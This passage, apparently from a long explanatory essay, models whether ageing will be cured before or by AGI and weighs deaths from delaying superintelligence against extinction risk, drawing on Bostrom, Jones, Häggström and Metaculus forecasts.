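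The last column is most relevant to anyone who doubts that ordinary research will succeed soon. Its average wait without AGI is twice as long as the first column's, but the two are almost the same if AGI has a hundredfold effect. Someone who expects fast AI progress can therefore be very pessimistic about ordinary ageing research and still expect a cure by about 2040.

In the first column with a tenfold effect, ageing is cured before AGI in 15% of cases. In another 8%, the cure arrives after AGI but before AGI has made any difference. In the remaining 77%, the cure comes later, with AGI's help.

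### What the model ignores

A constant yearly chance of curing ageing is unrealistic in the near future, because the treatments now in trials could at best delay several diseases and a new one would need years of testing. Suppose no cure were possible for ten years, but the median wait for one without AGI stayed at 34 years. The chance of curing ageing before AGI arrives would fall from 15% to 6% if the median wait for AGI is six years, but only from 41% to 37% if it is 24 years. If AGI arrives early, ordinary research would have almost no time to cure ageing first, and even less in a future like the one in *AI 2027*.

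The model also treats *a* and *b* as unrelated until AGI arrives. But progress toward AGI also improves narrow AI for biology, so *b* may be higher if AGI comes soon. AI companies could instead lower *b* by hiring the people and buying the computing power that biologists need.

Regulation could change which comes first as much as any discovery could. A slowdown that lengthened the median wait for AGI from six years to 24 would raise the chance that ageing is solved first from 15% to 41%, provided it did not also slow medical research. A war might delay both, but one that destroyed chip factories would delay AI more.

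The most serious omission is AI catastrophe, because in the model AGI can only help. Forecasters on Metaculus give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI, while people such as Häggström think the danger is far greater. If AGI had a 10% chance of killing everyone on arrival, humanity would die out before finding a cure in 8.5% of futures in the case with medians of six and 34 years. An average cure date such as 2041 would leave out those futures, because they have no cure.

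## Whether ageing research is still worth doing if superintelligence is near

The ageing treatments now in development need years more testing, and on the earliest forecasts AGI would arrive before most of them reached patients. If AGI then cured ageing quickly, much of that work would have been unnecessary. Some people in the field already place their main hope in AGI, because they don't expect anyone to cure ageing in their lifetime without it.

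### The substitution argument

A treatment helps people from the day it reaches them until something better replaces it. If AGI produces something better before the treatment reaches anyone, the work on that treatment helps nobody directly. People who advise donors have applied this reasoning to ageing, arguing that if superhuman AI is 30 years away, research that needs more than 30 years to benefit anyone isn't very useful. In *Artificial intelligence in life extension*, Michael Batin, Alexey Turchin and colleagues concede that this applies to their own proposals, writing that an early AGI would make decade-long research on drugs that slow ageing obsolete "even before their fruition".

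A stronger version of the argument is that money for biology should go to AI instead. The futurist David Wood describes this "AI first" strategy in Mindplex's *Solving aging* (2024) before rejecting it. If Amodei is right that AI could fit a century of medical progress into a decade, building that AI sooner might do more for patients than any project in biology. In 2015, Demis Hassabis presented a similar plan for his company DeepMind to "fundamentally solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. People mocked the plan online, but in 2024 he shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold.

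Even if ageing research kept all its value, it could still be a worse use of money than, say, work on making AI safe. This objection is separate from the substitution argument, which is that AGI would remove the value of the research itself.

### A therapy due in twenty years

Suppose a therapy will reach patients in 20 years, and AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year until then. The therapy has about a 10% chance of arriving before AGI if the median wait for AGI is six years, and about a 56% chance if it is 24 years. Someone who accepts the six-year median and expects AGI to bring an immediate cure should therefore think the therapy has about a 90% chance of coming too late.

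But a cure would not reach patients on the day AGI arrived. If *T* is the number of years until the therapy, *d* the delay between AGI and a delivered cure, and *m* the median wait for AGI, then

chance that the therapy comes first = 2^(−(T − d)/m)

as long as *d* is shorter than *T*. The table applies this to the 20-year therapy. "Average use" is the number of years for which patients would have the therapy before AGI's cure replaced it, counting zero when the therapy comes too late. All the figures are illustrative.

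| Delay between AGI and a delivered cure | Therapy first, AGI median 6 years | Average use | Therapy first, AGI median 24 years | Average use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.9 years | 56% | 19 years |
| 5 years | 18% | 1.5 years | 65% | 22 years |
| 10 years | 31% | 2.7 years | 75% | 26 years |
| 15 years | 56% | 4.9 years | 87% | 30 years |

The therapy's chance of coming first depends on *T* and *d* only through the gap between them, so a ten-year delay in delivering AGI's cure raises that chance as much as finishing the therapy ten years early. The substitution argument is therefore much weaker against quick projects. If the median wait for AGI is six years and its cure takes another five, a therapy due in ten years has a 56% chance of coming first, compared with 18% for one due in 20.

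Long trials are one reason to expect a delay, and a lack of factories and hospitals could be another. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress* (2025) that the biggest barrier to medical progress is a world economy too small to supply the infrastructure new treatments need. For example, more medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because these depend on large plants that make liquid helium.

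Barnett and colleagues write for an AI company, and their conclusion favours general automation over medical research. But if they are right, even AGI couldn't deliver a complicated cure until new industries had been built, so simpler therapies would be more valuable in the meantime. The delay would mostly affect treatments such as whole-body gene therapy. Manufacturers already make pills like metformin in enormous quantities, so a cure in pill form could spread much faster.

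### Insurance against late or disappointing AI

In the table, AGI always cures ageing after a fixed delay. But the Metaculus forecasts for five years after AGI put the chance of radical life extension at 65% and of extinction at 1%, which leaves about a 34% chance that people will be alive and still ageing.

This doubt could make the 20-year therapy much more valuable. With a median wait of six years, AGI arrives within 15 years in 82% of futures, which gives it at least five years to produce a cure before the therapy is ready. If 34% of those futures still have no cure, the therapy could be useful in up to 46% of all futures, rather than 18%. The 46% is an upper limit because some slow cures would still arrive before year 20. With Metaculus's earlier forecast of 35% for radical life extension, the limit would be about 70%. Doubt about what AGI will do for medicine can therefore strengthen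 the case for ageing research as much as doubt about when AGI will arrive.

Wood gives three reasons why AI might not deliver treatments for ageing: progress could stall, though he thinks this unlikely; AI could do catastrophic harm; or governments could block the development of superintelligence, perhaps through an agreement between the United States and China. Ageing research is good insurance against a stall or a ban, since people would still age and would need treatments developed without superintelligence. It wouldn't help if a catastrophe killed everyone, so a person who thinks that outcome likely has less reason to fund a therapy due in 20 years and more reason to want benefits soon.

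As insurance, ageing research would also bring only modest benefits at first, because the treatments now in trials would add a few years to an old person's life at best. If AGI took 40 years, however, researchers would have time to develop several generations of therapy, and stopping now would sacrifice much of that progress. A field that loses its funding also loses trained people, colonies of old animals and volunteers in long studies, and it can't quickly replace them if AI progresses more slowly than expected.

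### Keeping people alive until better treatments exist

Batin, Turchin and colleagues accept the substitution argument for early AGI but reply that "we cannot rely on" AGI being early. In their 2017 paper, they argue that if AGI arrives by 2037, most people alive in 2017 could use it to extend their lives almost indefinitely. If it arrives only towards the end of the century, most of them would benefit only if other treatments kept them alive until then.

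They therefore match treatments to three stages of AI. Narrow AI would get the most out of drugs that slow ageing. AGI would run experiments, monitor people's health daily and manage devices inside the body. Superintelligence would repair or replace the body with microscopic machines. Each stage only has to keep people alive until the next, so a treatment can be worth having even if it adds just a few years. The later stages are speculative, but the case for modest gains depends only on some better treatment eventually arriving.

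The benefit of a modest gain depends on a person's age. The next table shows the effect of a drug that cuts the age-related risk of death by 20%, assuming a cure arrives in 15 years. That is the average in the earlier model when AGI comes early and makes a cure ten times as likely each year. The seven-year column allows for a six-year trial and a year of review. The figures are illustrative and use the same death rates as the earlier tables.

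| Age now | Chance of living to the cure, no drug | Drug available in 7 years | Drug available now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 60 | 79% | 81% | 82% |
| 75 | 33% | 39% | 41% |

With the drug, about six more of every hundred 75-year-olds would survive until the cure, but almost no extra 30-year-olds would. It would do slightly more good if it were available today, and doctors already have some ways to reduce the risk of death, such as blood pressure drugs. Someone confident of a cure within 15 years should therefore probably pay to get existing treatments to old people before paying for new research.

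In *Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause*, Turchin, Milova and colleagues (2018) estimate the cost of helping more people live until radical life extension arrives. In the draft version, they suppose that it arrives in 2100, when the world has 10 billion people, and that a simple drug such as metformin has added three years to the average life. They estimate that 250 million more people would survive until then as a result. They put the cost of the clinical trials at $60 million, or 24 cents for each additional survivor, about 10,000 times cheaper than saving a life with malaria nets.

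The estimate of how many people would be saved is less far-fetched than the estimate of the price. About 62 million people now die each year, so a drug that delayed every death by three years would keep roughly 190 million more people alive until a cure. But the 24 cents covers only the trials. A reader of the draft calculated that giving five billion people metformin for 80 years, at two cents a day, would cost about $3 trillion. That is $12,000 for each additional person who lives to see the cure, which is more than it costs to save a life through some existing charities. Turchin replied that the drug might be cheaper in bulk, and that insurers might pay for it because it would postpone their medical bills.

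Nobody has yet shown that metformin slows human ageing. Turchin cited evidence that diabetics on the drug outlive healthy people, but another reader pointed out that doctors tend to move their sickest patients to other drugs, which would make metformin look better than it is. The estimate also credits the donor with all the trial's effects. If somebody else would have paid for the trial five years later, the donation adds five years of use, not eighty. It could still be a very good donation, but nowhere near 10,000 times better than malaria nets.

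### Research that AI would need

Some of today's research could help AGI cure ageing sooner. AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that Helen Berman and others began in 1971. David Baker, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, later warned that AI needs large amounts of good data to be useful in science, and that few databases contain it. Wood concludes that AI will need a similar collection of data on treatments that repair the damage of ageing.

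A powerful enough AI might manage without such data, but it would have to find many of the facts by experiment, because nobody has a complete set of rules for an ageing body. In the board game Go, by contrast, the rules are complete and a computer can play a whole game in moments. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started with only those rules, played itself 4.9 million times in three days, and then won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Amodei agrees that AI would need experiments to understand ageing, and expects it to run them itself.

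What matters, then, is whether a piece of research is slow because it needs thought or because it needs time.

| Research today | Why it is slow | If AGI arrives soon |
|---|---|---|
| Designing molecules, ranking drug candidates, reviewing papers | it needs skilled thought | AGI would do it far faster, so most of the work loses its value |
| Testing combinations of treatments in mice | mice take about three years to grow old | results already in hand would save AGI the wait |
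| Long human trials with stored blood samples | people age slowly | AGI could reanalyse them at once |
| Validating ageing clocks | it needs both clock readings and later deaths | a trusted clock would let AGI test its own drugs quickly |
| Trial networks and an approval route for ageing drugs | many people and institutions must agree | AGI's drugs would reach patients sooner |

Drug combinations show how AI and animal research fit together. Batin, Turchin and colleagues note that, even at a single dose per drug, testing every combination of 10 drugs takes 1,024 experiments, and 20 drugs would take more than a million. AI could pick out the most promising combinations, but it would need animal results to learn from. De Grey's foundation is collecting some by giving middle-aged mice several treatments that have each lengthened life on their own. Wood, who discloses being on its leadership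 team, says the mice can show which treatments help one another and which interfere, which even a superintelligence would struggle to predict by thought alone.

Starting a slow study now, instead of leaving it to AGI, brings the results forward by however long AGI takes to arrive. Suppose a study needs ten years of follow-up and AGI arrives in six. If the study begins today, the results will come in year 10, but if AGI has to begin it, they will come in year 16. If AGI arrived next year, starting now would save only a year, so very short timelines weaken the case for this research too, though less than they weaken the case for designing drugs by hand.

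AGI might also need different data from what researchers collect today. Bender's group argues that much of the data now used to train AI measures the wrong things, and a large new database could repeat the mistake. Stored samples are a safer investment than finished measurements because scientists can retest them with better methods, as they did with blood from the CALERIE trial.

### Spending AI's budget on ageing instead

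Some critics of AI companies argue for the opposite of the "AI first" strategy. They say that redirecting the hundreds of billions of dollars now spent each year on the race to superintelligence would raise funding for ageing research at least a hundredfold, and that researchers would then probably cure ageing sooner than AI would. Many of these critics would also welcome slower AI progress, but the claim that researchers would find a cure sooner can be tested separately.

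The hundredfold figure is about right, since $500 billion a year would be 110 times the whole budget of the US National Institute on Aging. It is less clear how the field could use that much. Fortune (2024) puts the cost of developing a new drug at more than $6.1 billion. At that price, $500 billion would pay for about 80 drugs a year, but the first would still take more than a decade. Several biotechnology companies took on ageing directly in the 1990s, and all failed or moved to other work. According to Fortune, most had underestimated the complexity, time and cost.

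Money can pay for more mice, trial sites and salaries, but training a biologist takes years. A sudden hundredfold increase in funding would probably go first to higher pay for existing researchers, and much of the rest would go to weak ideas. Over 20 years, the increase could achieve far more, as new people entered the field and funders supported unusual approaches.

The earlier model gives a rough idea of how much faster research would have to go to match the effect of early AGI. The average wait for escape velocity was 49 years without AGI and 15 years with early AGI and a tenfold effect. To cut the wait to 15 years without AGI, the extra money would have to make a cure about 3.2 times as likely each year. On the more pessimistic view of ordinary research, the averages were 100 and 21 years, so the money would have to make a cure 4.7 times as likely each year. If each tenfold increase in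 money doubled the pace of research, a hundredfold increase would quadruple it, which is between those two figures.

So the critics' claim is plausible on some assumptions and wrong on others. The doubling is a guess, and the model ignores the years it would take the field to grow. The 49-year average already includes some help from AI, and that help would shrink if the money left. But the model also leaves out the chance that AGI kills everyone, and including it would favour the critics.

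No one controls all AI spending, so no one can move it all to ageing research. Companies build data centres because they expect customers to pay for them, and if governments stopped the building, most of the money would go to other profitable investments. A tax or a large gift could redirect a small part of it. One per cent of $500 billion a year is $5 billion, and the field could immediately spend some of that on trials such as TAME, which need only funding to begin.

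## How deaths from ageing weigh against the risk of superintelligence

Ageing research can fail, but it is very unlikely to kill everyone. Superintelligence might cure ageing or cause human extinction, so anyone who wants it for a cure has to decide how much risk of extinction to accept. Bostrom analyses that decision in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counting only the interests of people who already exist.

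Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease. The surgery may kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. The patient might also do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which Bostrom thinks is misleading because someone who refuses to play roulette stays safe, while people who refuse superintelligence still die of old age.

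### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, he gives them 1,400 years, the average for people who kept the death rate of a healthy young adult. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

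(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97.1%.

The limit is so high because a successful launch would multiply remaining life by 35. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the left side would be (1 − x) · 60 and the limit would fall to Bostrom's second figure, 33.3%. A better life after the launch would raise both limits, to 98.6% and 66.7% if each year were worth twice as much as a year now.

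Life expectancy is an average, so it can rise even when most of the possible outcomes are fatal. At a risk of 97%, everybody would die immediately in 97 futures out of 100 and live for centuries in the other three. The calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise under the stated assumptions, and Bostrom has since stressed that this doesn't make such a risk acceptable.

### How long to wait for more safety

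In practice, people could also launch superintelligence later, after more safety research. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but some people would die before they could benefit. The best time to launch is when these two effects balance.

Let m0 be the yearly chance of dying before a launch and m1 the yearly chance after a successful one. Bostrom's 40 and 1,400 years are 1/m0 and 1/m1, so m0 = 2.5% and m1 = 0.07%. Let p be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose safety research reduces it at a continuous rate k. For a short wait, the effects per year of waiting are:

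- everyone gains a year of ordinary life, worth 1 year;
- the risk falls by kp, and avoiding a catastrophe is worth 1/m1 years, so this gains kp/m1 years;
- a share m0 of people die before the launch, and each loses an expected (1 − p)/m1 years.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the two gains exceed the loss, or 1 + kp/m1 > m0(1 − p)/m1. Rearranging this gives the risk at which people should stop waiting and launch:

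p = (m0 − m1) / (k + m0)

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current value each year, which makes k about 0.105. The rule then says to launch when the risk reaches 18.6%, after about 9.4 years. Bostrom gets the same answer in an appendix by a different method. He writes life expectancy as a function of the launch date and finds its maximum, which for a starting risk p0 is at

t = (1/k) · ln[p0(m0 + k) / (m0 − m1)]

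The table shows what happens at other dates. The figures are illustrative and use his assumptions.

| Wait | Chance of being alive at launch | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving both | Expected further years of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 50% | 700 |
| 5 years | 88% | 30% | 62% | 875 |
| 9.4 years | 79% | 19% | 64% | 910 |
| 15 years | 69% | 10% | 62% | 876 |
| 40 years | 37% | 0.7% | 37% | 537 |

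The exact date of superintelligence matters little to people now alive. Waiting either five or fifteen years would lower their life expectancy by only about 4% compared with the best date. But the risk of extinction would be three times as high after a five-year wait as after a fifteen-year one, which matters greatly to anyone who also cares about future generations.

How long it is best to wait depends heavily on how fast safety improves. The next table combines the rule's launch threshold with waiting times Bostrom reports.

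| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The optimal wait before launching superintelligence is short when safety research is very fast, because the danger soon passes. It can also be short when safety research is very slow, because people would die waiting for almost no improvement, but the launch is then still very dangerous. For example, if the risk of killing everyone is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the optimal choice is to launch immediately despite that risk.

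### Today's death rate and differences of age

Bostrom calculated these waits by assuming that 2.5% of people die each year, which makes waiting look more dangerous than it is. He chose that rate because it gives the right average of 40 remaining years. But because most deaths happen in old age, far fewer people alive today will die in the next decade than his model implies. His own count of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people a year.

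Using 0.75% in the rule lowers the launch threshold in the main example from 19% to 6% and lengthens the wait from nine years to 20. The death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, so the best wait on Bostrom's other assumptions is between nine and 20 years. This correction is an illustration and doesn't come from Bostrom, but it could roughly double the wait, which is a bigger change than several of his own refinements make.

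The next table applies the rule to people of a single age, using the death rates behind the earlier survival tables and a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. These figures are also illustrative.

| Age now | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 years | 3.5% |
| 60 | 11 years | 16% |
| 75 | 4.5 years | 31% |

On narrow self-interest, a 75-year-old should accept about nine times as much risk as a 30-year-old. Bostrom adds that people who are sick, poor or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. He concludes that the best launch date moves earlier if society gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off, as many theories of public policy do.

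One argument for a later launch of superintelligence is that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. The old would then have little to gain from a launch, while the young could lose the years that matter most. Bostrom rejects this view because people judge extra years by what old age is like now, with its illness and loneliness, and a cure for ageing would change that. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in a hypothetical trade for excellent health.

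### Discounting and risk aversion

The calculations so far value a year of life ten centuries from now as highly as next year. Many people care less about distant benefits, which economists represent with a discount rate. At 3% a year, Bostrom's 1,400-year life is worth only about 33 present years, and the 40-year life is worth 18. Repeating the launch-or-never calculation with these values lowers the highest tolerable risk from 97% to 44%.

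Discounting has much less effect on the waiting time. In the main example, Bostrom finds that it lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 6.7 years, because delay would postpone a better life as well as a longer one. If the improvement in quality is large enough, discounting can shorten the wait, so that impatient people want to launch sooner.

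Bostrom then allows for people who value extra years less as their lives get longer. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once, although the average outcome is the same as not playing. He uses a standard formula in which x years of life are worth x^(1−γ), up to a constant, and takes γ = 0.26 from studies of how people value health. With the discount rate and the assumption of a better life still included, the wait becomes 8.4 years.

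Even that value of γ implies that a person would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling their remaining life, since 0.6 · 2^0.74 is about 1. Many people would refuse a far smaller risk, and a formula that described their preferences would give longer waits. Studies that ask people to compare ordinary lifespans may also be a poor guide to how they would value a life of many centuries.

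### A short pause once AGI exists

Safety research will probably advance at an uneven pace. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions, change it and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then steadily slower progress as researchers run out of easy problems.

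The waiting rule shows why this favours a short pause. When k is large, the launch threshold is very low, so waiting is worthwhile even if the risk is already small. When progress slows, the threshold rises sharply. For example, suppose the risk is 20% when AGI is ready, then falls at a rate of 90% a year for four months, 50% a year for the next year, and 10% a year after that. After 16 months, the risk is about 4.6%. The threshold was 3.4% while the risk was falling by 50% a year, but it is 19% at the 10% rate, so people should launch.

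In this example, a year's pause just after AGI is ready would cut the risk from 20% to about 6%, while a year's pause beforehand, when the risk was falling by only 10% a year, would cut it to 18%. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, people should hurry towards AGI to leave time for a pause at the end.

He also considers a version with safety tests, in which the initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Every time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, researchers run another test, which a system with risk r fails with probability r. The best policy is usually to launch within a year or two if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They also help only if the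 people in charge are willing to act on the results.

A well-timed pause may be hard to arrange. The leading developer could pause to do more safety work until a rival caught up, and Bostrom finds this option fairly attractive because the pause would end by itself. But he thinks current leads are only a few months, much shorter than the 16 months in the example. A longer pause would require governments or an international agreement.

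A pause in AI development could go wrong in several ways. Development might move to secret or military projects, or to countries that refused to take part. Computers and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent, particularly if the people in charge always had decades left to live and saw no reason to hurry. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes. They are reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that a pause would usually do more harm than good.

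### If the cure comes late or never comes

All these calculations assume that a successful launch brings a cure for ageing immediately. The evidence on clinical trials suggests a delay, and ageing may be incurable. The table covers both possibilities and assumes that people die at Bostrom's rate of 2.5% a year until they get a cure. The last two columns use the main example, in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. All the figures are illustrative.

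| What a successful launch brings | Expected further years | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Launch when risk reaches | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cure at once | 1,400 | 97% | 19% | 9 years |
| A cure after 10 years | 1,099 | 96% | 18% | 9 years |
| A 50% chance of a cure | 720 | 94% | 18% | 10 years |
| A 10% chance of a cure | 176 | 77% | 15% | 12 years |
| 20 extra years for everyone | 60 | 33% | 6% | 20 years |
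| A 1% chance of a cure | 54 | 25% | 5% | 22 years |

A ten-year delay in the cure makes almost no difference to Bostrom's argument, because about 78% of people would still be alive when it arrived and would then live for more than a thousand years on average. Even long clinical trials therefore do little to weaken the argument. Doubt about whether ageing can be cured at all matters more, but a 10% chance of a cure is still enough to justify very high risks from superintelligence.

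Small chances can justify such large risks only because the possible gain in lifespan is so large. Anyone who reasoned this way would also have to accept a 25% risk of immediate death for a 1% chance of living 1,400 years. Most people would find that absurd, which is a reason to distrust any calculation that simply multiplies a huge lifespan by its probability. The row with 20 extra years avoids this problem, and it matches what most current ageing treatments could achieve at best. In that row, the best wait is more than twice as long.

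Bostrom also assumes that everyone gets the cure. If only the rich could afford it at first, a launch would put everyone at risk for the benefit of a minority, and the average gain would be smaller. He also does not model outcomes worse than death. Critics point out that the people who controlled a superintelligence might use it to dominate everyone else, and that medicine could keep their victims alive indefinitely. Even a small chance of such an outcome would lower the risk worth taking.

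### Why longer lives justify more risk than greater wealth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) weighs the risk of extinction against economic growth as well as longer life. (He isn't the Jones who modelled the automated laboratory.) In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones asks how many years people should keep using it.

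How long people should keep using AI depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 each per year, and economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times as much. Jones shows that people should keep using AI until this ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10. The ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

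How fast the ratio rises depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, people should use AI for 40 years. They would end up 55 times as rich, with a one-in-three chance of having died out. Under a more cautious standard assumption, where wellbeing has an upper limit, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is already too high and they shouldn't start at all.

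Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people adopt the technology, which makes it easier to compare with Bostrom's. It also allows AI to reduce ordinary deaths. Jones starts with a death rate of 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and considers a case in which AI halves the death rate and so doubles life expectancy to 200.

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | Highest tolerable risk, faster growth only | Highest tolerable risk, faster growth and half the deaths |
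|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 57.2% |
| Quickly | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| Very quickly | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the middle row, a year of life is worth 6 units of wellbeing at today's consumption and 7 with unlimited consumption. Even infinite wealth tomorrow would therefore justify a risk of at most one in seven. Ordinary growth would provide part of this gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

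Longer life has no such limit, because each additional year brings another 6 or 7 units. Jones says lower death rates are "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both concern whether people are alive. He discounts the future at 1% a year on top of the 1% death rate, for a total of 2%. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. That alone would justify a 25% risk of losing it. Jones calls this jump in acceptable risk, from about 4% to 25% or more, "the surprise" in SIEPR's article about the research, *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*

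Jones's results support Bostrom's central point that medicine is the strongest selfish reason to accept risk from AI. But Jones's limits are far below 97%, mostly because he discounts the future and considers a smaller medical gain. If AI ended ordinary deaths completely, the same formula would give a limit of about 53% in the middle row. When he discounts the future much less, he finds that just halving the death rate would justify risks of over 90%. This calculation includes future generations, who would also live longer, and the result is partly due to his assumption that birth rates stay the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster.

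Jones doesn't offer these figures as advice. He notes that delaying AI to make it safer may be better than adopting it immediately. He also notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, so they would tolerate less risk.

### People who do not exist yet

Critics of Bostrom make the same point. His model depends only on each person's chance of dying, so it also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest very long lives. Hardly anyone would accept the second deal, even though it is arguably better for humanity because the survivors could have children and rebuild. Bostrom replies that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not. He adds that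 the second deal would also leave people with very unequal lives. Those replies explain why someone might reject the second deal, but they don't make the first one attractive.

In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom took the impersonal view and came close to the opposite conclusion. He later summarised the paper as showing that even very long delays in developing technology can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. For example, if a good future would last a billion years, raising its probability by one percentage point would be worth 10 million years of it, and so would justify a delay of up to that length.

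A version of the waiting rule also applies to this view. If only humanity's survival matters, individual deaths don't affect the decision, and the downside of waiting is the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose that chance is 0.1%, and the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The best wait is then about 38 years, and the risk at launch is 0.9% rather than 19%. These figures are illustrative, and a higher chance of other catastrophes would shorten the wait.

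People can give some weight to both views. In the main example, someone willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations could wait almost 20 years instead of nine, which would reduce the risk of extinction from 19% to about 6%. Even a modest concern for people who don't exist yet therefore changes Bostrom's recommended dates greatly.

He accepts that the person-affecting view may not be right on its own, but says it is worth studying because it could be part of a more complete moral view, just as his earlier papers studied the impersonal view. He also argues that the person-affecting view is closer to how societies behave, since governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations. His critics answer that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any.

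Some people defend Bostrom's approach more strongly, arguing that delaying AI could deprive billions of living people, including the critics' own parents, of treatments that would save them. They also reject any moral theory in which the number of possible future people is so large that everyone now alive hardly counts. At least one such defender concedes that his case for speed depends largely on his belief that the risk is low. If the risk is low, the two moral views disagree much less, because a delay would remove little danger.

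### Consent and what people want

Patients decide for themselves whether to have heart surgery, but a few companies or governments could launch superintelligence on behalf of everyone. Häggström calls Bostrom's silence on consent elitist. He concedes that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a total ban, but thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

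He also doubts that people want what Bostrom's formulas assume. He guesses, without survey evidence, that if most people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they'd accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would find the question crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. People may come to want a treatment once it exists, even if the idea repels them now. But anyone who dismisses their present wishes as confused is risking their lives on the basis of what they ought to want.

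Many people would also sacrifice years of their own lives so that their children could grow up, and many want humanity to continue after they are gone. On concern for family, Bostrom thinks that younger people's wish to save their parents and grandparents with an early launch roughly cancels out older people's willingness to wait for their grandchildren. Häggström objects that this covers only people alive today. No opposing wish cancels out the wish for humanity to survive, and that wish would make people of every age more cautious.

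The last worry is about how readers will use the paper. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström thinks this lets him defend a modest claim about one moral view while readers take away a much bolder one, that humanity should hurry. He faults Bostrom for publishing this half of the analysis first and leaving the impersonal half for a later paper that may never appear. The complaint has some force, since a figure like 97% is easy to quote without its assumptions, but it doesn't show that the calculation is wrong.

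### What a delay of a year or two would cost

Häggström also feared that the paper would encourage Amodei to rush ahead. In September 2026, Amodei instead called for AI companies to slow down, in the hope of gaining an extra year or two. About 62 million people die each year, so about 124 million would die during a two-year delay. If AI would cure ageing, deaths on that scale seem to be a consequence of his proposal.

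They are an upper limit. Suppose AGI would arrive in six years and produce a cure five years later. A one-year delay would move the cure from year 11 to year 12. Everyone who dies in the first 11 years would die with or without the delay, so any extra deaths would come in the twelfth. Some people who die that year would die in accidents or in other ways that the cure couldn't prevent, and a few would be too ill to save. The cure also might not come at all. If it has a 65% chance of arriving, as Metaculus forecasters estimated for radical life extension within five years of AGI, a year's delay would deprive at most about 40 million people of it on average.

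This is still a terrible loss, comparable to the deaths in a world war. But extinction would also kill everyone alive, so each percentage point of risk to 8.3 billion people means 83 million expected deaths. Suppose the cure is certain if the launch goes well, and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Then about 56 million of the 62 million people who die during a one-year delay would have received the cure without the delay. The delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points, even if we give no weight to future generations. A two-year delay has to lower the risk by about twice as much.

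If the cure is doubtful, the case for delay is slightly stronger. People who die during the delay lose only a chance of a cure, while in a catastrophe everyone would also lose the years they would have lived without a cure.

Whether a year of delay would lower the risk by 0.7 points depends on how large the risk is and what people do with the time. If the risk is 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year lowers it by one point and the delay is worthwhile. If the risk is only 5%, the same rate of progress lowers it by half a point, which isn't enough by this narrow measure. Someone who thinks the risk is already well below 1% has no reason to wait a year on behalf of people now alive.

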